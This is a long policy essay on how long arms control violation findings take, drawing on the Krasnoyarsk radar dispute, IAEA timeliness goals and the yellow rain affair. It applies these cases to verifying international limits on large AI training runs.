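# From suspicious signal to finding of violation: how long arms control judgements take, and what that means for detecting covert AI training

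## How a suspicious signal becomes a finding of violation

Arms control agreements are promises between states, often rivals, to limit certain weapons, give them up or never acquire them. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001), the defence analyst Brad Roberts counted more than 30 such measures that the United States had joined in the previous four decades, covering nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional arms. Because rivals do not take each other's word, they monitor one another with their own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, which treaties call national technical means. Many agreements add declarations and on-site inspectors. At first, this monitoring usually produces only ambiguous evidence, such as a tremor that could be an earthquake or a building that seems to have the wrong purpose. American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia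 in 1983, but the Soviet government did not concede until 1989 that the radar broke a treaty.

Such delays also matter for researchers' proposals that governments limit, or at least declare, the training of the most powerful AI systems. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a version in which the United States and China must announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. This rule would also produce ambiguous signals, and the arms control record is the best available guide to how long governments take to resolve them.

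### The stages, and the sum that matters

A dispute begins with an anomaly, an observation that would not be expected from a compliant party. The next step is corroboration, which means checking the anomaly against independent sources or further measurement. Then comes interpretation, which means deciding what the corroborated facts are and whether the agreement forbids them. Either of these questions can stall a case. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, sorted a dozen American charges against the Soviet Union along these lines. Six were mainly disputes about facts, such as whether underground nuclear tests had exceeded an agreed yield. Two were mainly about wording, such as whether encrypting the radio data from missile tests "impedes" verification. Two more involved both problems, and two fitted neither description.

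Political confirmation is the decision by a government, an alliance or an international body to state officially that a party has breached its obligations. That official judgement is called a finding. The response comes next, and may range from a protest to sanctions, rearmament or an attack. Cases do not always follow this order, since a government may accuse first and look for corroboration afterwards.

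The time that all this takes has two parts:

detection latency = time to first anomaly + analysis time

Detection latency is the time from the start of a violation until the monitoring side is confident enough to act. Analysis time is the part of that period after the first anomaly is found. Political confirmation can come before or after the monitoring side reaches that confidence. If a government will not act without its allies, the months it spends persuading them count as analysis time. A government that is ready to act alone may treat the official finding as a formality or never seek it.

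Whether a given latency is short enough depends on the violator's breakout time, the time it needs, from starting, to gain the advantage that the agreement was meant to prevent. An agreement passes the test if

detection latency + response time < breakout time

Suppose a state begins cheating on 1 January and needs twelve months to break out. Inspectors notice something odd on 1 June, their government is sure of its case on 1 December, and an effective response takes another four months. The response is complete fifteen months after the cheating began, so the agreement has failed, even though the first signal came seven months before breakout. To respond in time, the government would have had to finish its analysis in less than three months instead of six.

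The right-hand side of the inequality can also change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. The follower's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so by month 24 it would need only 5.74 months. In the model, voluntary cooperation stops being worth its monitoring cost once that time drops below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. These dates are unreliable because they depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario. The more robust finding is that an analysis quick enough in the first year of an agreement may be too slow in the third.

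American policy once used a similar standard. O'Neill recalls that the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations asked that verification allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. Daley applies the same idea to AI. He writes that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

### The nuclear inspectorate's timetable

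The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their civilian nuclear material out of bombs, has tried to turn the test into a working schedule. It starts with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency then estimates each material's conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate assumes the state has already built every plant, tested the processes and finished the non-nuclear components. It excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

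*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". The agency used this rule to set goals for how soon its inspectors should be able to notice the sudden loss of a significant quantity.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
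| The same, as pure compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Every goal in the table is at or beyond the long end of the conversion range. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished weapon parts about three weeks before the next monthly check. The goals also set only how often inspectors look, so they limit the time to the first anomaly but not the time taken by analysis, political confirmation and response. The criteria that the agency developed between 1988 and 1995 set inspection frequency without regard to differences between states. In 1999 the agency concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in a particular state remained in peaceful activities, and it may accept longer detection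 times where such a conclusion holds. In the early 2000s it began drawing up plans for individual states, starting with those for which it had reached this conclusion.

### Who has the authority to decide

In some disputes, one government announces its own judgement. A US statute requires the President to report to Congress each year on other countries' compliance. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) mainly covers January to December 2022, so an event in January 2022 waited about fifteen months to appear in the April 2023 edition, though a government can announce a judgement sooner if the matter is urgent. According to the U.S. Department of State (2024), the intelligence agencies supply the evidence, the department drafts the text, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur. Other governments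 are not bound by the judgement. Roberts found that numerous allies regarded the United States as chronically unreliable in confirming and sharing evidence of cheating, though he suspected that some of them also found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to agree to penalties.

Other agreements send disputes to a joint commission of the parties. The 1972 agreements on strategic arms and missile defence created the Standing Consultative Commission, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles created a similar body. Governments can exchange explanations there in private and sometimes settle a misunderstanding. But the accused party is a member, and the commission cannot find a violation without its consent. Roberts quotes a US secretary of defense who called the Standing Consultative Commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

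The IAEA uses a third arrangement, in which an international board can find against a state over its objection. Under Article XII of the agency's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The IAEA defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. The definition includes no minimum quantity and no test of intent, so the governors must judge whether a lapse in reporting counts as non-compliance. They are government representatives and vote as their governments instruct them.

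After the Board, a case can go to the Security Council, which Roberts describes as the final arbiter for the major multilateral treaties. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution there. Distance also affects how much governments care about a violation. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. A multilateral finding carries more authority than a national one, but it needs the votes of governments that the violation may not threaten.

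### Two ways of being wrong

Whoever judges the evidence can raise a false alarm, where an anomaly or finding points to a violation that did not happen, or miss a real violation. O'Neill complains that officials usually discussed only missed violations. In 1979 Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, described an official scale that graded verification by its chance of detecting a violation, with 90 to 100 per cent counting as "high confidence". A government could score 100 per cent on that scale by accusing the other side every year regardless of the evidence, but no treaty would survive that. An honest description of a monitoring system therefore needs both the share of violations that lead to an accusation and the share of innocent cases that do. For a given body of evidence, demanding more proof before making an accusation lowers both shares.

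How strongly a piece of evidence should move an observer follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of cheating divided by the probability of compliance:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the party is cheating than if it is not. If a government puts the chance of cheating at 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9. A satellite picture that is six times more probable under cheating raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises them to 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. Another analyst's reading of the same picture would add almost nothing, so corroboration has to come from separate sources.

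An observer who began by thinking guilt 50 per cent likely would have reached 86 per cent after the first picture alone. O'Neill stresses that people with different experience of the other side can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about guilt, so more argument over the picture will not bring them together.

The probability of cheating is also not enough to decide whether to accuse. O'Neill assigns a value to each of the four possible outcomes (accusing or not, when the other side has cheated or has not). From these he concludes that a government should accuse when the odds of cheating exceed the harm of a false accusation divided by the harm of a missed violation. If a missed violation would be three times as harmful, odds above 1 to 3 are enough, and the government in the example should accuse after the first picture. If a false accusation would be three times as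 harmful, the odds must exceed 3 to 1, and the government has to wait for the second picture.

If the second picture takes eight months to arrive, the cautious government is better protected against a false alarm but has added eight months of detection latency. If the violator breaks out in the meantime, the government has missed the violation. Waiting is worthwhile only while new evidence is still coming. After that, further delay just amounts to a stricter standard of proof.

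Where to set the standard is a political judgement, not a scientific one. Daley's example is the failed negotiation of a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both figures reflected how much doubt each government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

Better instruments do not always remove the doubt either. O'Neill modelled a case in which one side chooses whether to cheat and the other watches a single imperfect indicator. With a poor indicator, which flags 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of innocent cases, the inspected side cheats 53 per cent of the time, and a warning means a 63 per cent chance of guilt. With a better one, which flags 76 per cent and 10 per cent, cheating falls to 12 per cent, but a warning means only a 50 per cent chance of guilt. The likelihood ratio rises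 from 1.5 to 7.6, but the prior odds of cheating fall by a larger factor because the better indicator deters it. O'Neill offers the model as an aid to reasoning, not a source of numerical predictions. Still, it suggests that officials in a regime that deters cheating well may find it harder to believe a true alarm, which could lengthen their analysis.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate about detection stopped too early. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In "After Detection — What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that a state will cheat even under the best inspection system if it thinks it can "discourage,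 circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

Roberts describes how Iklé assessed the possible reactions to a violation. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. Economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured government might not want to endanger other policies over a violation it could no longer undo. He divided military measures into two kinds. "Restorative" measures bring back the balance that would have existed without the agreement, and Iklé saw that these deter poorly. A violator who escapes detection gains, and one who is caught only returns to that balance, so the expected gain from cheating is positive unless detection is certain. "Punitive" measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, a penalty larger than one ninth of the gain from undetected cheating makes the expected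 gain negative. But the injured side must also accept a heavier defence burden and the risk of a sharper arms race, and must convince the other side beforehand that it will do so.

A response meant to restore the balance fails to do so if it comes after breakout. Each month of analysis also gives the violator another month to prepare excuses, divide the other side's allies or make the violation a settled fact.

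Writing forty years later, Roberts thought Iklé had been too gloomy about the tools, since governments had built commissions, inspectorates and sanctions procedures that did not exist in 1961. But he found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime in the offending state. Most proposals for AI agreements do not address what should follow detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying and enforcing limits on AI, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify what response would deter a violator. Daley calls for consequences agreed in advance, such as tighter inspection or the loss of reciprocal market access, but leaves open who would judge an ambiguous case.

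## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute involved better physical evidence than most. The radar was too big to hide, and the treaty mostly limited things that satellites can photograph. Even so, the US government took six months after discovering the radar to tell Congress that it "almost certainly" broke the treaty, and another year to say so without that qualifier.

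### Why the treaty limited radars

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against each other's long-range missiles. Both governments feared that if one built such a defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it. A 1974 amendment limited each side to one small defensive system, around its capital or a missile field.

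A missile defence needs interceptor rockets, and radars that find incoming warheads and guide the interceptors to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) states that large radars take several years to build, while interceptors need much less preparation. A government that wanted to break the treaty would therefore build the radars first, then quickly add the interceptors. By limiting radars, the negotiators lengthened the breakout time.

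The negotiators could not ban large radars, because both countries relied on them for warning of an attack. They worried about phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish and can follow hundreds of objects at once. Because these radars could serve for either warning or defence, the negotiators restricted where they could be built. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border facing out gives the longest warning, but it cannot follow warheads that have flown past it towards targets inland.

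A supplementary provision, Agreed Statement F, restricted phased-array radars whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million. Such a radar was legal at a permitted defensive site or test range, or if it was an early-warning radar that met the border rule. It was also legal anywhere, facing any direction, if its purpose was to track objects in space or to check compliance with arms control agreements. The Soviet Union relied on this last exception to defend the Krasnoyarsk radar, and satellites can photograph a radar's position and direction but not its purpose.

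### A radar in the wrong place

The new radar stood near the village of Abalakova, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* dated the start of construction to about 1979, while Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air* puts the approval of the construction documents in 1980. The violation had therefore been under way for roughly three or four years before the satellite found the radar and American analysts had an anomaly to examine. An earlier Los Angeles Times article, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, attributed the late discovery to cloud and the long Arctic night, which can prevent even the best photographic satellites from seeing a site.

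The fullest official statement of the American case is in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, instructions that President Ronald Reagan approved for a review of the treaty in 1988. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border, faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, and was not at a permitted defensive site or test range. If it was an early-warning radar, its location and orientation alone made it illegal.

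Other features suggested that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an early-warning radar. It resembled radars that Soviet officials had described that way. Its antenna face had the right tilt for watching the horizon at long range, where an attacking missile first comes into view. It also covered a major gap in the Soviet warning network.

In the autumn of 1983 General Richard Ellis, the US representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty, and asked for construction to stop. Starodubov called the charge groundless and refused. He said the radar would track objects in space, including the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft. Ellis replied that, from its location, the radar could not follow the launch, entry into orbit or landing of any current Soviet manned spacecraft. *Siberian radar facility called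 most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), a *Washington Times* article based on a leaked secret report, made the exchange public. The Federation of American Scientists, which doubted most of the administration's charges, agreed that the radar was poorly suited to tracking satellites. It estimated that the radar could follow fewer than 10 per cent of the satellites then in orbit, and that the large radars around Moscow already covered those satellites.

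These features had high likelihood ratios, because engineers who wanted a satellite tracker had little reason to copy an early-warning design, tilt it at the horizon and aim it at a gap in the warning network. An analyst who multiplied the ratios together would have overstated the case, since the tilt came with the copied design and was not independent evidence. But the gap in the network was separate from the design, and both were evidence of an early-warning radar.

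| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1979–80 | Construction begins |
| July 1983 | A US satellite detects the radar |
| Autumn 1983 | The United States raises it in the Standing Consultative Commission; Moscow says it is for tracking objects in space |
| January 1984 | Reagan reports to Congress that it is "almost certainly" a violation |
| February 1985 | Reagan reports that it is a violation |
| October 1985 | Moscow offers to stop building if Washington gives up new radars in Greenland and England |
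| September 1987 | Three members of Congress tour the site |
| October 1987 | The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halts construction |
| July 1988 | Moscow offers to dismantle the radar if Washington abides by the treaty for another nine or ten years |
| August 1988 | A review of the treaty ends without agreement |
| September–October 1988 | Gorbachev offers the site to an international space agency; Moscow then announces its transfer to the Soviet Academy of Sciences |
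| September 1989 | Moscow agrees to dismantle the radar without conditions |
| 23 October 1989 | Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admits the violation |

### What was it for?

An inland radar is bad at early warning, which did not fit the American explanation. According to the report that Gertz obtained, the same radar on the north-eastern border would have given the Soviet Union six more minutes' notice of an attack. It was hard to see why Moscow would break a treaty to build a worse radar.

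Some American officials concluded that the radar's real purpose was battle management rather than early warning. Battle management means working out where each warhead is heading, directing interceptors at it and checking whether they hit. The site was near important missile bases that a missile defence might protect. Officials also pointed to other Soviet activities, such as tests involving air-defence radars, as signs that Moscow might be preparing a national missile defence.

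Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists thought the radar had a different military purpose, guiding weapons against satellites, because it faced the region of space where a Soviet interceptor launched from the Baikonur space centre might meet its target. If they were right, the Soviet claim about space tracking was nearly true, and the radar's legality remained open, since the treaty did not specify why a country might track satellites. The analysts rejected the battle-management theory because the radar had only one face, stood hundreds of kilometres from the areas it would have to defend and lacked the additional radars that a defence would need.

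Soviet insiders later gave a more mundane explanation, which was cost. Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two former Soviet experts who took part in the arms control negotiations, described the decision in a 1995 book, and the analyst Michael Krepon retells their account in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A legal site such as Norilsk, in the Arctic, had harsh weather and no infrastructure for construction. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the inland site because it was cheaper, and space tracking became the cover story. Shevardnadze gave the US Secretary of State, James Baker, the same explanation in September 1989.

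The Federation's analysts had considered this possibility in 1984 and dismissed it. They argued that the Soviet Union had plenty of experience building in the Arctic, and that ships could supply a suitable port there. Their facts were right, but they underestimated how much the Soviet military would risk to save money.

Technical evidence also supports the view that the radar was built for early warning rather than battle management. Its design frequency was about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency that modern battle-management radars use. Such a low frequency suits long-range detection, but it makes tracking less accurate, and nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere can easily blind the radar. The congressional visitors of 1987 found fragile windows, dependence on outside power and no protection against nuclear blast. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* remarked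 that their impression of shoddy work added little to what Americans already knew, and that the surprise was that the tour had happened at all. US officials never quite gave up the battle-management theory. In the 1988 instructions they called the building "at least an early warning radar" and added that it could help a missile defence to assess an attack.

### The legal question closed first

Washington did not need to settle whether the radar was for early warning or battle management to decide whether the treaty forbade it. Article VI ruled out an inland early-warning radar, and the treaty allowed battle-management radars only at permitted defensive sites and test ranges. The radar could have been legal only if it was for space tracking or compliance monitoring, so American analysts only had to rule out those two purposes.

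Outsiders reached a verdict sooner than the government did. By 5 August 1983, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) was already accusing the administration of staying silent about a Soviet violation of the treaty. In its January 1984 report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), the administration wrote that the radar "almost certainly constitutes a violation" because of its siting, orientation and capability. In its February 1985 report (Reagan Library, 1985), it cited the same three features and stated that the Soviet Union "has violated the ABM Treaty".

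Little had changed in between. In *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a classified White House directive issued that month, Reagan cited two developments that had strengthened the assessment: construction had continued, and Moscow had offered no credible alternative explanation. The continued construction was weak evidence, because a government that believed its radar was legal would also have kept building. The lack of a credible explanation was better evidence, because a government with a real space-tracking radar should have been able to explain how a radar in that position would do the job. Even so, the extra year mostly gave Moscow time to answer.

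More time might have produced proof of the radar's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists noted reports that Soviet officials had told the Americans the radar's function would become clear once it was complete. But to accept that test, Washington would have had to let Moscow finish building what the treaty was meant to prevent.

By the late 1980s few people in Washington still disputed that the radar violated the treaty. Both houses of Congress voted almost unanimously to call it a violation, and prominent supporters of arms control, including Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, publicly rejected the Soviet explanation. A Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, also acknowledged in a reference note on 24 December 1986 that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inwards.

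### Why Moscow took so long to say so

The two countries' commissioners met every spring and autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission, which could not find a violation without the accused side's consent. According to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, before Reagan the Americans complained there in private, and the Soviets either gave an adequate explanation or stopped the activity.

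That procedure suited problems that Moscow could fix without conceding anything. On one occasion the Americans suspected that new Soviet construction was for missile silos. The Soviets explained that the structures were command centres, and eventually laid out the pieces where American satellites could see them. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw an air-defence radar operating during missile-defence tests. The activity stopped soon after they raised it, though the two sides took until 1978 to agree on what was forbidden. The commission could resolve such problems even when relations were bad. In December 1987, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of moving two missile-defence radars to an electronics plant at Gomel. Moscow denied any violation, but it let American inspectors visit and destroyed the parts in the winter of 1988–89.

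Krasnoyarsk was different because a quiet adjustment could not fix it. The violation was the position of an enormous building, and the only remedy was to demolish it. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who wanted a harder line, thought the commission was the wrong place for such a case because it was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and "the problem is violations". By 1988 the US government had largely stopped asking questions. It instructed its delegation to the treaty review to keep the meeting to a week at most, avoid technical discussion and seek only information about how Moscow would correct its violations.

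Moscow meanwhile had a complaint of its own to bargain with. In July 1983, the month the satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar, the US Air Force ordered a large phased-array radar for its early-warning station at Thule in Greenland. A similar replacement followed at Fylingdales Moor in England. Soviet negotiators argued that these were new radars of the type the treaty restricted, and that neither site was on the edge of American territory. Washington answered that both stations had existed in 1972 and that it was only modernising them.

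The Soviet complaint was serious. Smith and two other members of the American team that negotiated the treaty thought the new radars were probably violations, although another member, Sidney Graybeal, strongly defended them. John Rhinelander, the team's legal adviser, put Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70 on a scale where 100 meant the clearest possible violation. But the treaty's wording on new deployments left room for the American reading, and neither radar could have done much to defend the distant United States. Washington refused Moscow's October 1985 offer, which would have traded a clear Soviet violation for two debatable American ones.

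The later Soviet offers had a different aim, which was to hold Washington to a stricter reading of the treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration had begun to argue that the treaty allowed the testing of mobile and space-based missile defences if they used new technologies such as lasers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* describes a July 1988 offer to give up the radar in return for an American promise to observe the treaty. Viktor Karpov, the Soviet official who presented the offer, still maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

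The US government was also unsure how to respond to its own finding. A "material breach" is a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty. In July 1988 the president's advisers split three to two in favour of declaring one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988). The Defense Secretary and the heads of the CIA and the arms control agency supported a declaration, and the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it. The opponents argued that a declaration would be empty unless the United States was ready to leave the treaty or commit a comparable violation, and it wanted to do neither. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* added the military argument that if the treaty collapsed, the Soviet Union could build a national missile defence relatively quickly.

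Reagan compromised by ordering his delegation to press for demolition at the review. When the review failed, the U.S. government warned in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that it would "have to consider" declaring a material breach. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, that there was no time left to declare one.

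The United States had more success by refusing to conclude any agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, which Gorbachev wanted, while the radar stood. But admitting the violation was humiliating for Moscow. In October 1988 a West European ambassador there told the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract a confession and the Russians equally determined not to make one. That helps to explain why Moscow kept offering to convert, hand over or trade away a building it had already stopped constructing.

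When Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly" violated the treaty, he said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that he said it took four years, which would date the inquiry from about the time Gorbachev came to power. Shevardnadze implied that the military had misled the civilian leaders. That may well be true of the early years, but Katayev had written his note nearly three years before the speech. For at least part of the delay, somebody in Moscow knew that the radar violated the treaty while the leadership was still bargaining over it.

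### What the delay cost

In early 1985 American estimates put the radar's completion in 1987, and Gertz later gave 1988. The February 1985 finding therefore came two or three years before the radar could have worked, and even a finished radar would have needed interceptors and other radars to form a defence. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in 1985 that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. The congressional visitors found two empty buildings in September 1987, and Gorbachev stopped the work a month later. The radar never operated, so the Soviet Union gained no military advantage from it during the six years of argument.

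That was partly luck, because American pressure had not stopped the work before then. Pentagon officials argued in 1988 that, even after the halt, the Soviets could quickly fit the standing buildings with equipment, which would have given Moscow a head start on the slow part of a missile defence. The United States therefore insisted that the Soviets demolish both buildings and blow up their foundations, not just remove the equipment. In February 1990, four months after Shevardnadze's speech, the Soviets had still not begun to take the radar down, although a large crane had reportedly arrived at the site.

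## Yellow rain and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

At Krasnoyarsk, the two governments were arguing about a building that both could see. In the same years, Washington made two other accusations against Moscow, based mostly on sick people, their memories and small samples. One was that Soviet allies were spraying poison on villages in South-East Asia, which nobody has ever substantiated. The other, which proved correct, was that an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had come from a military laboratory. Both fell under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, making, stockpiling or transferring germ and toxin weapons. The convention has no inspectorate to settle such disputes.

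### The charge of toxin warfare

After communist forces took power in Laos in 1975, they and their Vietnamese allies attacked the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight them. Hmong refugees in Thailand described poison falling from aircraft, most often as a yellow liquid that sounded like rain when it hit the roofs. Khmer Rouge soldiers fighting the Vietnamese in Cambodia made similar claims, and so did Afghan resistance fighters after the Soviet invasion of December 1979. The US embassy in Bangkok apparently sent Washington its first telegram about the refugees' accounts in September 1978, calling them "raw information rather than confirmed fact".

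*The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) describes how the dispute grew. The Carter administration protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979, and in December 1980 the UN General Assembly voted to send a group of experts. Laos and Vietnam refused to admit them. In December 1982 the experts reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor disregard them.

American chemists had found no known chemical weapon in the samples that refugees handed over. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in US Army medical intelligence, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins that some grain moulds produce. A University of Minnesota laboratory tested a leaf and stem from Cambodia and reported finding three trichothecenes. On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical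 evidence" of toxin warfare.

Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, used declassified memos to reconstruct the weeks before the speech. Watson reported the Minnesota result within the government on 17 August. Two weeks later the office of Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, asked her to prepare it for publication. She and her colleagues thought this "ill-advised", because no second laboratory had confirmed the result. Burt advised Haig to keep the result from the press for the moment, to achieve "maximum impact".

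The sample was doubtful. It had come from a Thai officer, and someone had noted mould growing on it, which could have produced the toxins. An American doctor who had examined patients from the same incidents attributed their illnesses to malaria, other natural disease and possibly battle fatigue. Political confirmation came 27 days after the laboratory result. The US Army's own laboratory did not have a test it trusted until October 1982, a year later.

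Haig set out the full case in a report to Congress in March 1982, and his successor, George Shultz, added to it in a second report in November. The two reports listed some 400 alleged attacks between 1975 and June 1982. The evidence was mainly interviews with refugees and soldiers, the yellow samples, and laboratory reports of toxins in those samples and in people's blood and urine.

### From poison to bee faeces

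In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, examined some yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American laboratories had been testing similar samples since 1979 without identifying their main ingredient. Scientists in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples and found mainly pollen in every one. US officials explained the pollen as part of the weapon. Watson told reporters in November 1982 that it helped the dried poison lodge in the lungs, and called the agent a "very clever, clever mixture".

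Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was sceptical and took samples to Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that she found pollen from plants common in South-East Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf. A batch of poison from a Soviet factory should have been uniform. In April 1983 Meselson described the spots by telephone to Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Seeley concluded that the spots were bee faeces. Later examination supported him by showing that the pollen grains were empty husks, as they are after bees have digested them.

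In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert, Pongthep Akratanakul, went to Thailand to find out whether bees could produce anything like rain. Near Chiang Mai they watched huge numbers of wild honeybees leave their nests and fly too high to be easily seen. For several minutes the bees dropped faeces over an acre or more, leaving hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. An American government team witnessed further showers in April. When investigators showed bee spots to Hmong refugees who had reported chemical attacks, some identified the spots as the poison.

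Chinese scientists had already solved the same puzzle. In 1976, villagers in Jiangsu province feared that a yellow rain was poison from aircraft, and researchers from Nanjing University traced it to bees. The researchers published their findings in 1977, a year before the embassy's telegram, but Western investigators heard of them only in 1983.

### Testing the toxins again

The bees explained the spots, but not any toxins in the spots or in people's blood. Other laboratories looked for those toxins, and Meselson and Robinson collected the results.

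| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 of blood and urine | In nearly 40 per cent |
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 of leaves, powders and other material | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 of leaves, powders and other material; 20 of blood and urine | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | None |

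In a yellow powder from Laos, the Minnesota laboratory reported 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, the highest level it found in any sample. The American and British government laboratories tested portions of the same powder with methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and found nothing.

Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed in storage. A US Navy researcher had found that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. But refugees dated this powder to March 1981, and it reached Minnesota seven months later. The toxin would have had to survive those seven months and then decay before anyone else tested it. The blood samples raise a similar difficulty, because in monkeys the main breakdown product of T-2 is a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours, and refugees gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks.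 Meselson and Robinson suspect contamination, because the Minnesota laboratory had worked for years with larger amounts of the same toxins.

A positive test also means little unless unexposed people test negative, and the two sides disagree about whether they did. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report from the US military's medical intelligence centre that lists 24 of 146 unexposed people as positive. If that is right, a positive result was at most about 2.4 times as likely in an alleged victim as in an unexposed person, which would raise a 10 per cent suspicion to only about 21 per cent. *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (Katz and Singer, 2007), the main published defence of the charge, instead counts 26 positives among 146 alleged victims and reports that every unexposed person tested negative. Both accounts give a total of 146, so they may describe the same people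 under different labels.

### Asking the witnesses again

The first interviewers did not set out to test refugees' accounts. The US Army team that went to Thailand in October 1979 interviewed only people who claimed to have witnessed attacks, and Hmong interpreters chose them. Its questionnaire began by asking about their health "prior to this incident", which assumed that an incident had occurred. Many refugees also hoped that cooperating would help them gain asylum in the West.

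In November 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments began a more careful investigation that lasted three years. It re-interviewed witnesses, then questioned other people who had been in the same place. A man who had claimed to have seen attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about them from others. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most attacks in Laos had supposedly happened said he had never experienced one. Three families from neighbouring houses could not agree to within four months on the date of an attack, although earlier interviewers had recorded exact days.

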